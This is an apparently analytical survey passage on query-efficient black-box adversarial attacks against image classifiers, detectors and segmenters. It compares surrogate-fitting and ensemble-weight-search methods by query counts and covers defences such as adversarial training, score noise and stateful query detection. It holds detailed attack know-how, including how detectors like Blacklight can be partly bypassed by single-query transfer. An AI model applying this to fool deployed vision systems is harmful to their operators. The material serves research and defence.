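### How the coefficients differ from ensemble weights

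CSEA's coefficients make the surrogates' combined output resemble the victim's. Ensemble weights only have to produce a perturbation that works on the victim, even if the ensemble's predictions don't resemble the victim's.

The coefficients can also be negative, and they don't have to sum to 1. In the earlier example with three pixel values, the victim's gradient was (0.8, −0.2, 0.566), and the best cosine weight search could reach was 0.8. A least-squares fit to enough varied queries would give coefficients close to 0.8 and −0.2, and a cosine of 0.825.

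On real networks, a surrogate can match the victim's outputs closely without giving a useful gradient. *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats these as separate properties. It notes that networks trained on the same data usually predict alike, yet perturbations often fail to transfer between them. It also cites an imitation with very low accuracy whose perturbations transferred well.

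Fitting a surrogate to the victim's outputs does constrain its gradient a little. If the surrogate matches the victim on an image and on a slightly perturbed copy, its slope between the two must be roughly right. But n such copies fix the slope in at most n directions, and even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. In the remaining directions, the attacker depends on how similar the surrogate already was to the victim.

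### What CSEA achieved

Yuan and He attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels. The table gives the mean and median number of queries and the failure rate. "CSEA with memory" also trains the surrogates on the queries from earlier test images.

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 432; 235; 6.8% | 940; 885; 0% |
| P-RGF | 122; 62; 7.8% | 1,021; 390; 29.4% |
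| TREMBA | 121; 64; 9.1% | 1,125; 868; 8.8% |
| CSEA | 74.2; 31; 0% | 930; 511; 3.0% |
| CSEA with memory | 43.2; 4; 0% | 860; 432; 2.8% |

In untargeted attacks, CSEA needed 38% fewer queries than the best earlier method and never failed. In targeted attacks, it needed about as many queries on average as SimBA, which uses no surrogates and fooled the victim on every image.

Before refinement, the fitted combination fooled the ResNet on 90.9% of the images. Yuan and He call this stage direct transfer, although the attacker has already used queries to fit the surrogates. On images that needed refinement, the block search took 113 queries on average, or 141 with the blocks in random order. If the 113 figure applies to the ResNet, refining the remaining 9% of images added about ten queries to the overall mean of 74, so fitting the surrogates must have used the other 64 or so.

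Reusing earlier queries cut the mean number of queries for untargeted attacks by 42% on the ResNet and by 83% on a DenseNet, where it fell from 65.4 to 11.4. The median fell to four on both models. Reuse helped targeted attacks much less, reducing queries by 8% and 21%.

The results on ImageNet are weaker. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, CSEA had a mean of 190 queries, a median of 42 and a failure rate of 1.8%. Yuan and He report 197, 24 and 0.3% for the Square Attack. If the means cover only successes, counting each failure as 1,500 queries (CSEA's limit) raises them to about 214 for CSEA and 201 for the Square Attack.

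The test conditions may also have favoured CSEA. Yuan and He's figures for Bandits and Subspace Attack on this network are identical to those Yan and colleagues had obtained with a perturbation budget of 5% of the colour range. CSEA had a larger budget of 16 levels, about 6%. However, the older experiments allowed more queries, up to 10,000 per image.

The phrase "low-dimensional spaces" in the paper's title describes only part of the method. The three coefficients and 256 blocks are low-dimensional, but the attacker also uses the victim's outputs to change every parameter of three networks, so the search has far more dimensions than the image has pixel values. The coefficients can hardly account for the number of queries either, because one query to a ten-class victim gives ten equations for three unknowns, and a few queries would be plenty to set them. The ablations in the main paper don't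 test the coefficients without the retraining, so we can't tell from them how much the low-dimensional part contributes.

### Matching slopes as well as scores

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) train the surrogate's gradient directly in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*. Their method, LeBA, starts with one ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and alternates between a transfer attack on this surrogate and SimBA steps on the victim. In the SimBA steps, the attacker changes small blurred spots, more often where the surrogate's gradient is large.

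Each SimBA step gives two images that differ by a known change Δ, and the victim's probability for the correct class on each, p before the change and p′ after it. The attacker trains the surrogate so that its own slope along Δ matches the victim's:

⟨g_s, Δ⟩ ≈ γ (log p′ − log p)

Here g_s is the gradient of the surrogate's log-probability for the correct class, and γ corrects for a difference in scale between the two networks. The squared error in this equation is the backward loss, while a forward loss compares the probabilities themselves. LeBA collects 24 query results before each update.

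The experiments used the same 1,000 images and ℓ2 budget as the P-RGF tests. The attack on Inception v3 took a mean of 295.7 queries with an unchanged surrogate. The forward loss alone reduced this to 276.8, the backward loss alone to 257.8, and both together to 243.8. Fitting the surrogate's gradients therefore saved about twice as many queries as fitting its scores, which supports the distinction between similar predictions and similar gradients.

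Across five victims, updating the surrogate saved between 5% and 18% of the queries. Most of LeBA's lead over older methods comes from alternating transfer with SimBA, which doesn't require updating the surrogate. On Inception v3, this combination alone cut SimBA's mean query count from 874.5 to 295.7. The benefit of updating also depended on the surrogate. With VGG-16 in place of ResNet-152, updating barely changed the mean (336.6 queries without it and 337.8 with it), although the success rate rose slightly.

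Jiancheng Yang and colleagues also tested whether the learning carries over to new images. They froze the surrogate after the first 1,000 images and used it on 1,000 others. Attacks on Inception v3 took a mean of 151.3 queries, compared with 183.0 with the original surrogate. Attacks on the other four victims took 2% to 12% fewer queries. The surrogate evidently learned something about the victim that wasn't specific to the first 1,000 images.

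Suya, Chi and colleagues had less success with an earlier attempt, in which they tuned their local models on the labels the victim returned during attacks on earlier images. They tried three ways to combine transfer with queries, and only starting from transferred perturbations was generally useful. Tuning may have worked less well partly because labels don't include gradient information.

### Answering in the victim's place

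Before the attack begins, an attacker can also train a surrogate to be easy to fit. Simulator Attack, one of the competing methods in the TinyImageNet experiments described earlier, does this with meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks from a few examples. In *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Ma, Chen and Yong (2020) ran Bandits against 14 to 16 networks of their own and recorded the queries and outputs. Each training task contains 100 pairs of queries to one network. A ResNet-34, called the Simulator, trains briefly on the first 50 pairs and then predicts the outputs for the other 50. The prediction errors determine how to change the Simulator's starting parameters so that it learns the next task faster.

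The attack is Bandits with the Simulator answering most of the queries in place of the victim. Each iteration uses two queries. The victim answers those in the first ten iterations and in every fifth iteration after that, and the Simulator answers the rest. The attacker keeps retraining the Simulator on the ten most recent pairs from the victim. An attack of 110 iterations therefore takes 60 queries to the victim, compared with 220 for ordinary Bandits. With these settings, the saving can't exceed a factor of five unless the Simulator also makes the attack finish in fewer iterations.

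The result tables show at most about a twofold reduction in queries over the baseline, although the abstract claims several orders of magnitude. In untargeted attacks on four CIFAR-10 classifiers with an ℓ2 budget, the mean query count fell from 66–151 to 34–92. The TinyImageNet results given earlier amount to savings of 13% to 30%.

An untrained Simulator achieved most of the reduction in queries. Against one CIFAR-10 classifier, Bandits needed 151 queries on average. With a randomly initialised ResNet-34 as the Simulator, the mean was 105, and meta-learning lowered it to 92. The median was 52 with either network. Bandits changes the image at every iteration, so querying the Simulator instead of the victim lets it take more steps per victim query, even if the Simulator's answers are poor. This probably explains most of the saving. Meta-learning helped mainly on hard images, where it reduced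 the largest query count from 1,470 to 834.

### Attacking thousands of images together

The methods described so far get little training data from any one image. QueryNet, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, attacks thousands of images at once and trains several surrogates from scratch on the victim's pooled answers. With 9,500 images, one round of queries produces 9,500 training examples. The attacker searches over the surrogates' architectures as well as their parameters.

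For each image, the attacker generates a perturbation with each surrogate, scores all the candidates, and submits only the one with the lowest weighted loss across the surrogates. This avoids querying the victim with perturbations that the surrogates predict will fail.

Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ℓ2 budget of 3 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), QueryNet needed an average of 9.5 queries per image, compared with 70.0 for the Square Attack. On MNIST, the averages were 5.3 for QueryNet and 192.0 for the Square Attack. These savings are much larger than LeBA's, even though QueryNet's surrogates start untrained. But an attacker with one image would have only a handful of training examples, so the 9.5 average applies to a large batch of images, not a typical single attack.

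### Training without the victim's data

CSEA, LeBA and QueryNet all learn from perturbed versions of real images. *KOEnsAttack* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic images instead, because it assumes that the attacker has no images like the victim's training data. It also assumes that the attacker sees only the victim's top label. A generator makes the images from random noise, and its training loss encourages an even spread across the classes. The attacker then changes each image in small steps until two surrogates, VGG-13 and Inception v3, disagree about it. At least one surrogate must be wrong about such an image, so the victim's label is sure to be informative.

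Both surrogates learn to predict the victim's labels. An additional loss pushes their scores for the other classes towards perpendicular, which is nearly the opposite of CSEA's consistency loss. The surrogates are meant to agree with the victim while learning different things about it, so that a perturbation that fools both is more likely to transfer. Stored images let the attacker continue training without generating new ones each time.

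The table gives success rates for PGD perturbations built on the finished surrogates. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Victim | Training queries | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 2 million | 92.1% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 3 million | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 4 million | 60.5% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 4 million | 15.2% | 78.2% |

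Rival methods had 8 to 10 million queries on the last three datasets and usually did worse. The main text doesn't state the perturbation budget, so readers can compare these rates across methods within the paper but not with rates from other experiments.

Both new components helped. In untargeted attacks on TinyImageNet, a basic version without either fooled the victim on 40.0% of images. Adding the perpendicular loss raised this to 47.7%, adding the harder images instead raised it to 64.5%, and adding both raised it to 78.2%. Keeping the surrogates different helped even though both were imitating the same network.

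Even with millions of answers from the victim, the attack was less successful when the victim's architecture differed from the surrogates'. With the same two convolutional surrogates, the targeted success rate on CIFAR-10 was 97.8% against ResNet-34 but 51.8% against a vision transformer.

### When does fitting pay?

The papers count training queries differently in their mean queries per image. In CSEA, LeBA and QueryNet, the queries that train the surrogates are also attempts to fool the victim, so the mean includes them. Simulator Attack trains on the attacker's own networks and uses no victim queries before the attack, although training takes 72 hours on a data-centre graphics card. *KOEnsAttack* makes its training queries before the attack, so a count of queries per attacked image would not include them.

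A fair comparison spreads the training queries over all the images. If training takes T queries, each later attack takes q, and the attacker has n images, then

cost per image = T/n + q

Fitting saves queries over a method that needs q_0 per image only if n is greater than T/(q_0 − q). For example, take the 3 million training queries that Chaoyong Yang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and assume one query per attack afterwards. Ignoring differences in success rate, the break-even points are:

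| Queries per image with the alternative | Images needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500,000 |
| 100 | 30,303 |
| 1,000 | 3,003 |
| 10,000 | 300 |

Training an imitation of the victim is therefore most attractive when the victim returns only labels and the attacker has no good surrogates, since the alternatives can take thousands of queries per image. There is much less reason to train one when the victim returns scores and similar models are publicly available.

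LeBA needs no extra queries to train its surrogate because it reuses the ones its attacks already make. Making those queries only for training would be inefficient. The first 1,000 attacks on Inception v3 took about 244,000 queries, and the training saved about 32 queries on each new image, so the attacker would have to attack about 7,700 more images before the savings matched the queries used.

When an attack reuses earlier queries, its mean query count also depends on how many images are in the test. CSEA with memory starts with nothing to reuse and can learn from up to 999 earlier images by the time it reaches the last one. With the same method and victim, a test on ten images would probably give a higher mean than a test on 1,000. Plotting total queries against the number of images attacked would show how quickly the learning reduces the queries needed per image, which a single mean can't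 show.

Fitting the surrogates to the victim can save almost no queries when transferred attacks already succeed on the first query, as they usually did in the untargeted ImageNet experiments. Even an attack built on a perfect copy of the victim would need one query.

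## Is the low dimension what saves the queries?

The usual explanation for the low query counts is that weight search has few variables. In the notes accompanying their code, Cai and colleagues reason that the search needs few queries because its space has only as many dimensions as there are surrogates. In their paper, they treat the number of queries as proportional to the search dimension. Yuan and He motivate CSEA with a stronger claim, that the work a search requires typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

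Proportional growth agrees with the earlier calculation for gradient estimates. Exponential growth describes exhaustive search, which would be impractical for weights too. An attacker who divided the total weight among 20 surrogates in units of 0.1 would have 20,030,010 combinations to try. BASES avoids this by moving step by step from a single starting point. Image-space attacks also move step by step, so exponential growth can't explain why weight search needs fewer queries.

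Both versions of the argument also need the unstated premise that the small space contains perturbations that fool the victim. Suppose an attacker could only make the whole image brighter or darker. A handful of queries would exhaust that one-dimensional search, but most images would probably keep their labels. The argument from dimension depends on an expectation that Cai and colleagues state elsewhere, that their space is dense with successful perturbations. They also acknowledge as a limitation that the queries have to span a large space.

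### What a small space contains

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) measured how often an attack succeeds when its space shrinks and nothing else about the space improves. PGD could change only a random subset of each image's pixel values, using the true gradient of a ResNet-50, and was tested on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack did not search by queries, so the experiment measures only whether the space contains adversarial examples. Success fell as the subset shrank, and fell sharply once the subset held less than about a tenth of the pixel values.

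The results for different subset sizes nearly coincide when Godfrey and colleagues plot them against an effective budget:

ε_eff = ε · (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here m is the dimension of the attacker's space, d is the number of pixel values, and p identifies the norm. The exponent 1/q is 1 for an ℓ∞ budget and 1/2 for an ℓ2 budget. Both values follow from a linear loss, as in the earlier calculations. Under an ℓ∞ budget, changing a random tenth of the pixel values achieves about a tenth of the possible change in the loss. Under an ℓ2 budget, a random m-dimensional space contains about √(m/d) of the gradient's length. The same pattern appeared on smaller networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

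If the rule extends down to 20 dimensions, a random space of that size is useless. Changing 20 random pixel values by 16 levels would work about as well as changing all 150,528 of them by 0.002 levels. Under an ℓ2 budget, an attacker limited to 20 random directions would need a perturbation 87 times as long as one that uses the full space.

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, turn the missing premise into a formal condition. They scale the victim's gradient to length 1 and project it onto the attacker's space. The space is "adversarially viable" at level α if this projection has a length of at least α on all but a share δ of the images. For a classifier with a nearly flat decision boundary, the share of images that the attacker can fool within the space is then at least roughly

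P( D(x) ≤ α · ε ) − δ − γ

D(x) is the victim's output divided by the length of its gradient. For a linear classifier, this ratio is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. γ is the share of images on which the gradient is too weak to follow. The dimension affects this bound only through α, which is about √(m/d) in a random space.

For 20 random directions, α is 0.0115, which gives the factor of 87 again. The earlier example with 20 surrogates had the same number of dimensions, but the best combination of the surrogates' gradients had a cosine of 0.48 with the victim's gradient. On a linear loss, an attacker using that combination would need a perturbation only about twice as long as an attacker who could use the full space.

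Dohmatob and colleagues also show how to find a good space that stays fixed across images, by taking the m directions that account for most of the victim's gradients over many images. If these directions hold 80% of the gradients' squared length on average, the gradient has a cosine of at least 0.5 with the space on at least 73% of the images. Finding these directions requires the victim's gradients, which a query-only attacker doesn't have. Weight search uses the surrogates' gradients instead and recomputes them for each image.

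Their theorems cover two-class classifiers and perturbations in a linear space. The perturbations that PGD produces from 20 weights generally don't form a linear space, and a targeted attack has to reach one class out of 1,000, so the bound gives no success rate for BASES. It still explains how one space can be much more useful for an attack than another of equal dimension.

### The same start, followed by two different searches

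The clearest evidence in favour of weight search is the comparison by Cai and colleagues, described earlier, with a hybrid that falls back on the Square Attack when the first query fails. On DenseNet-121, both searches began with the same perturbations, which succeeded on 75.5% of the images. If we take the test set as 1,000 images, this left 245 failures:

| | Weight search | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
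| Failures rescued | 239 of 245 (98%) | 83 of 245 (33.9%) |
| Final success rate | 99.4% | 83.8% |
| Query limit | 50 | 500 |
| Further queries per failed image, counting unrescued images at the limit | about 4 | about 410 |

The result was similar on VGG-19, where the first query succeeded on about 54% of the images. Weight search succeeded on about 91% of the remaining images, and the Square Attack on about 23%.

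The mean number of queries per image splits into two parts. If p is the success rate of the first query and R is the average number of further queries on the images where it failed, then

mean queries = 1 + (1 − p) · R

Both attacks had the same p, so R accounts for the entire difference between their means (2.1 and about 101). This is strong evidence that weight search is the better way to continue after a failed transfer attack.

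The comparison between weight search and the Square Attack is weaker evidence about dimension, because the two searches also use different information. Weight search uses the surrogates to build every query, while the Square Attack uses them only for the first. A fair test of dimension would let both searches use the surrogates for every query.

The formula also shows how much the start can save when the dimension stays the same. Suya and colleagues cut the Square Attack's mean query count by 95% by giving it a surrogate-based start, although the second stage still searched the full image. Transfer must have succeeded on about 95% of the test set if the images on which it failed were of average difficulty, and on even more if they were harder.

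### Most attacks end before the search has covered the weights

About three-quarters of weight search's successes on DenseNet-121 came on the first query, before any weight had changed. The others needed little searching. The mean over all successes was 1.8 queries, so those that took more than one must have averaged about 4.3, and they typically ended within about two rounds of changes. The same calculation for VGG-19 gives an average of 5.6 queries.

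A typical successful search therefore adjusted only two or three of the 20 weights and stopped well before the 41 queries that a full pass takes. It would have taken the same number of queries with 200 weights, as long as the first few changes had been equally useful.

Because of that condition, the dimension does matter somewhat. By the earlier estimate for perpendicular gradients, the two versions of one weight give different signs at 1.4% of positions with 20 surrogates, and would do so at 0.7% with 80. Changing one weight has less effect in a larger ensemble because each surrogate contributes less to the sum, though the attacker can compensate with larger steps.

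Cai and colleagues compared single-weight updates with updates along the exact full gradient on 100 images and found that the single-weight updates do as well. This supports weight search in one way, because two queries about one weight are evidently enough for a useful step, while two queries about one pixel value achieve almost nothing. But a low dimension is supposed to save queries by reducing the number needed to measure the gradient. If an attacker who gets the whole gradient without using any queries does no better, the number of queries needed to measure it was probably not what limited the attack.

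Random guessing could produce similar query counts. Suppose equal weights have failed on an image, and a fraction r of all other possible weights would succeed. An attacker who drew weights at random would need 1/r more queries on average, regardless of the number of surrogates. The counts above would match if r were about 30% on DenseNet-121 and 22% on VGG-19.

Images surely differ in r, because if they all had the same value, the standard deviation of the query count on VGG-19 would be about 3.5, not the reported 5.4. Still, these averages are consistent with either a search guided by the victim or a few random attempts in a space where many perturbations work.

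### More weights, fewer queries

In attacks that made stop signs vanish from a detector's output, adding surrogates reduced the number of queries even though it raised the dimension of the search. The mean fell from 8.5 queries with two surrogates to 2.0 with five, whereas growth in proportion to the dimension would have raised it to about 21. The pattern was similar on classifiers. With four surrogates instead of 20, weight search had fewer weights to adjust but lost its lead over TREMBA at higher query counts.

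A larger ensemble also starts from a better perturbation, which could hide the extra queries needed to search more weights. Cai, Tan and Asif's segmentation experiments help separate the two effects because they report results before and after the search for several ensemble sizes. The table shows targeted attacks on Cityscapes, averaged over four victims. The first two columns of results give the percentage of pixels in the chosen region that took the target label. The last gives the share of the remaining pixels that the search changed.

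| Surrogates | No weight search | 20 queries | Remaining pixels changed by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 66.4% | 51% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 75.0% | 66% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 76.7% | 64% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 80.2% | 69% |

The search achieved more with five weights than with two for the same number of queries, so a better starting perturbation can't be the only reason larger ensembles do well. Adding the third surrogate made the equal-weight starting perturbation worse but the final one better, apparently because it gave the search useful alternatives.

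Targeted attacks on detectors show the same trend. With at most five queries, the average success rate across five victims was 48.7% with two surrogates, 57.4% with three, 66.3% with four and 67.7% with five. Five queries allow only two rounds, so with five surrogates the attacker directly adjusted at most two of the five weights.

More surrogates can also replace queries. In untargeted segmentation attacks on Pascal VOC, an equal-weight ensemble of two surrogates reduced the mIoU of victims with ResNet-101 backbones to 35.4%. Adding twenty queries lowered it to 28.0%, while adding four surrogates instead lowered it to 24.5%. On Cityscapes, the queries were more effective, lowering the mIoU from 8.5% to 3.2%, compared with 4.9% for the additional surrogates.

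These ensembles all have between two and five weights, so 20 queries are enough to try changing each weight at least once. The experiments therefore can't show whether extra weights hurt the attack when there are many more weights than queries.

Dimension also poorly explains why some methods need more queries than others. Cai and colleagues list both ODS and GFCS at 1,000 dimensions, yet ODS needed more than twice as many queries as GFCS on VGG-19.

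### The same two weights in four conditions

The earlier tests of weight balancing on detectors use the same two surrogates in every condition, so the dimension stays fixed. The table gives the success rates against one victim, RetinaNet, on Pascal VOC at a budget of 10 levels.

| | No weight search | Weight search |
|---|---|---|
| Equal starting weights | 11.6% | 24.3% |
| Balanced starting weights | 30.9% | 53.2% |

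The success rate varies almost fivefold with no change in the number of weights.

Weight search still helped after balancing. It multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 2.4 starting from equal weights and by 2.5 starting from balanced ones. On COCO, the factors were 3.2 and 2.4.

The second surrogate seems to have helped mainly because later queries could search over the ensemble weights. Attacks using Faster R-CNN alone succeeded on an average of 28.7% of images across the five victim models. Adding YOLOv3 with balanced weights and no weight search gave 27.9%, and weight search raised this to 48.7%.

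That is a large gain for such a limited search. With two surrogates and sign steps, only the ratio between the weights matters, so the attacker searches along a single line for at most two rounds. If trying a few evenly spaced ratios worked as well, the attacker would need the victim model's outputs only to know when to stop.

### Repeated attempts and extra PGD steps

Each additional query is another attempt, and one of several attempts may succeed even if the weights aren't improving. Later attempts may also use better-optimised perturbations. The published pseudocode suggests that each PGD run continues from the last selected perturbation, though neither it nor the notes to the code confirm this. If each run does continue, the extra steps may account for part of the gain.

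The success rates on the surrogates themselves are consistent with extra optimisation. Giving one surrogate more weight should normally lower its loss and raise the other's. But in the experiments by Cai, Tan and Asif, weight search starting from balanced weights raised the success rate on both, from 71.1% to 86.0% on Faster R-CNN and from 85.7% to 96.9% on YOLOv3. Additional PGD steps could produce this result, and so could the scoring, if a surrogate counted as fooled whenever any of the five images fooled it.

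Better weights are a third possible cause. If a perturbation fools one surrogate by a wide margin, the attacker can shift weight to the other and still fool the first. We can't tell from the success rates alone how much each cause contributed.

Cai and colleagues came closest to testing the attack without feedback when they replayed perturbations tuned on VGG-19 against ViT-L-16. The later attempts succeeded on about 55% of the images on which the first had failed, compared with 91% for weight search on VGG-19 using the victim's scores. The gap may reflect the value of feedback, but ViT-L-16 may also be harder to attack because it resembles the surrogates less than VGG-19 does.

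A direct test would choose the weights at random and leave everything else unchanged. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2023 paper reports one. The triangular maps described earlier come close to this test for individual images, because the share of a triangle where the victim's loss is negative is the probability that uniformly random weights would succeed. Averaging that share over the images on which equal weights failed would show how well random guessing works with three surrogates.

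The TransferBench comparison tests whether an attacker needs any feedback, but not whether random reweighting would match a guided search on the same ensemble.

Several changes to the experiment would separate the possible causes:

| Change to weight search | What the difference in success would measure |
|---|---|
| Choose between the two new sets of weights by tossing a coin | The value of the victim's scores |
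| Keep the weights equal and run more PGD steps before each query | The value of changing the weights |
| Start every PGD run from the original image | The value of accumulated PGD steps |
| Divide the 20 surrogates into groups and give each group one weight | The effect of the search dimension |

Only the last change tests the dimension. An attacker could run the search with 2, 5, 10 and 20 free weights, keeping the surrogates and starting perturbation the same. If a low dimension saves queries, the searches with fewer free weights should need fewer queries to reach the same success rate. They may also leave more images unsolved, because two free weights can produce only a small part of the perturbations that 20 can.

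### What the argument establishes

An attacker can explore a family of perturbations with few queries when a few numbers describe the family and many of its members fool the victim. The dimension argument omits the second condition but is sound if we add it. Using surrogates satisfies that condition, whereas twenty random directions would have the same dimension but almost no chance of success.

A low dimension isn't necessary for a low query count either. In the untargeted attacks described earlier, GFCS typically needed only a handful of queries against two ImageNet classifiers, with one surrogate and a nominal search space of 1,000 dimensions.

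The experiments therefore suggest that the surrogates account for most of the savings in queries. They produce all the first-query successes and bring many of the other images so close to success that a small change is enough. Restricting the search to the surrogates' perturbations probably helps on these images, judging by how poorly the Square Attack did from the same start. It is unknown how much the victim's scores help on classifiers, beyond the benefit of trying again.

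The dimension could become a constraint in much larger ensembles. With 1,000 surrogates, one pass over the weights would take 2,001 queries. An attack that stopped after two or three changes would not need the full pass, but one that had to adjust most of the weights would need as many queries as some image-space attacks.

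## How do these attacks fare against defended classifiers and multimodal models?

Most of the victim models so far had no protection against adversarial examples. A defender can train the classifier to resist perturbations, disturb the scores it returns, or watch for suspicious series of queries. Multimodal models pose a different problem for weight search because they take images and reply in text, without returning class scores.

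### Victims trained on adversarial images

In adversarial training, a network learns from images that PGD has perturbed against it. The method of Madry and colleagues looks for network parameters θ that minimise

E[ max J(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here J is the training loss, which is high when the prediction is wrong, and E is the average over the training images. The maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget, and PGD approximates it for each image.

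In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy ran 13 black-box attacks, including BASES, against two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels, a quarter of what Cai and colleagues allowed. The attacks were untargeted, so any change in the network's prediction counted as a success. BASES searched over the ensemble weights of ten normally trained surrogates. It succeeded on 81.1% of images against the normally trained ResNet-50 and on 2.8% against the adversarially trained one.

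The same attacks did no better on larger networks with more elaborate adversarial training. The table gives success rates on four adversarially trained victims. AutoAttack is a widely used set of attacks that has full access to the victim.

| | AutoAttack | Square Attack | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
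| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

AutoAttack shows that these networks still have adversarial examples within the budget, but attacks that use standard surrogates rarely find them. On the ResNet-50, BASES succeeded on only six or seven images for every 100 on which AutoAttack succeeded. The Square Attack, which searches in image space without surrogates, succeeded on 37. Image-space search clearly works better here, although it had up to 1,000 queries per image and BASES had only 20 rounds of weight changes.

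A longer weight search would probably not have closed the gap. With a perturbation budget of 16 levels, BASES succeeded on 13.8% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and doubling its queries raised this to only 14.1%. Doubling TREMBA's queries raised its success rate from 32.7% to 37.8%. At 4 levels, BASES stayed at 2.6% when PGD ran for 40 steps instead of ten. The ten surrogates evidently produce few perturbations that fool this model, however they are weighted.

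### Surrogates with similar training

Djilani and colleagues then gave the attacks adversarially trained surrogates. The new ensemble for BASES apparently consisted of two networks, a WideResNet-101-2 and a Swin-B. The table's last column shows an attack that takes sign steps with momentum on the WideResNet alone and doesn't query the victim while building the perturbation.

| Victim | BASES, standard surrogates | BASES, adversarially trained surrogates | One adversarially trained surrogate, no queries |
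|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 17.9% | 16.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.4% | 12.0% | 12.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1.2% | 12.0% | 9.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 and Swin-L combined | 4.8% | 11.8% | 7.6% |
| Swin-L | 1.3% | 12.6% | 8.9% |

Changing the surrogates raised BASES's success rate on Swin-L tenfold, to nearly half of AutoAttack's. It also put BASES ahead of the Square Attack on Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, though not on ResNet-18. If the new ensemble did have only two members, the search also had fewer weights to adjust, but that can't explain the improvement, because the same two surrogates did far worse than the original ten on the standard ResNet-50.

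*RobustBlack* also compares the networks' gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of adversarially trained victims were more similar to those of adversarially trained surrogates than to those of standard surrogates, even when the networks had very different designs. This similarity is the cosine in the earlier formulas that limits how much any set of weights can achieve.

The queries may have contributed little. An attack using one surrogate and no queries did slightly better than BASES on ResNet-18 and came within about four percentage points of it on the other three defended victims. Part of that difference may come from BASES's second surrogate, because Swin-B is a smaller model from the same family as Swin-L, with the same kind of adversarial training. Separating the effect of the queries from that of the second surrogate would require the success rate of BASES's first query, which the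 tables don't include.

The combined victim in the fourth row mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained network and a standard one. It resists AutoAttack about as well as Swin-L does, but BASES with standard surrogates succeeded nearly four times as often on it as on Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its standard component makes it vulnerable to perturbations built on other standard networks. If so, such a mixture can be more vulnerable to transfer attacks than a good result against a white-box attack suggests.

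They also point out that publishing a well-defended network gives attackers a better surrogate for other defended networks. They examined 20 leading ImageNet defences and found none that accounted for this risk. Even so, the best attack result against a defended victim in the table is 12.6%, so adversarial training remains effective against every attack they tested at this budget.

### Disturbing the scores

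A defender can also leave the network as it is and make its answers less useful to an attacker. Among the defences *RobustBlack* reviews, one adds Gaussian noise to each image, another randomises the network's internal features, and a third changes the logits to steer score-based attacks in the wrong direction while preserving accuracy. All three are meant to disrupt the small differences between the scores of successive queries.

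In the earlier example of a single pixel value, losses of 4.3004 and 4.2996 gave a slope of 0.0008 / 0.02, or 0.04. If the defence added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each loss, the error in the slope would have a standard deviation of about 0.71, almost 18 times the slope. If the defence instead rounded the losses to two decimal places, both would be 4.30 and the slope would be zero.

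Weight search compares whole perturbations, so it may depend less on such small differences. If two sets of weights give losses of 1.5 and 1.2, noise of 0.01 will almost never reverse their order. Rounding could still hurt targeted attacks. If the target class has a probability below 0.005 on both perturbed images, a victim model that rounds probabilities to two decimals returns zero for both, and the attacker can't tell which set of weights is better.

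Unreliable scores don't affect an attack whose first query succeeds, because the attacker hasn't used any scores by then. When an attack needs more queries, the effect of unreliable scores depends on how much the scores were helping, which the experiments on weight search don't establish.

Tests against existing attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences against black-box attackers who adapted to them. On each of two datasets, seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25%.

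### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Most classifiers process each image separately and keep no record of it. A stateful defence stores past queries and checks them for signs that a user is building an adversarial example step by step. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced this approach. Its detector turns each image into a short vector and measures its distance to the nearest stored vectors, because a long run of near-identical images suggests an attack.

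*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes four parts common to most stateful defenses: the classifier, a method of extracting features from each query, a store of earlier queries, and a similarity threshold. When a new query is too similar to a stored one, the service can reject it or suspend the account. In *Blacklight* (2020), the features are a set of hashes, which are short codes computed from coarsely rounded pixel values. Comparing them takes much less computation than comparing the vectors in the first detector, which its inventors had built only for small images such as those in CIFAR-10. Blacklight reduced the success rate of some leading query-based attacks to 0%.

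The first kind of detector starts checking only once it has stored k queries, and each alarm uses up k + 1 of them (*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, 2022). With k = 50, an attack of 10,000 queries could raise up to 196 alarms. An attack of only three queries couldn't raise any unless the detector had already stored enough other queries.

Blacklight compares individual queries to detect slight variations on one image. A weight search submits only such variations, so Blacklight could in principle detect it at the second query. But the first query of an attack has no earlier one to match. If a perfect detector rejected every query after the first, weight search would become a plain transfer attack. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, its targeted success rate would fall from 96% to about 54% on VGG-19 and from 99% to 75.5% on DenseNet-121. Their untargeted attacks took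 1.2 queries on average, so roughly 80% or more would still succeed.

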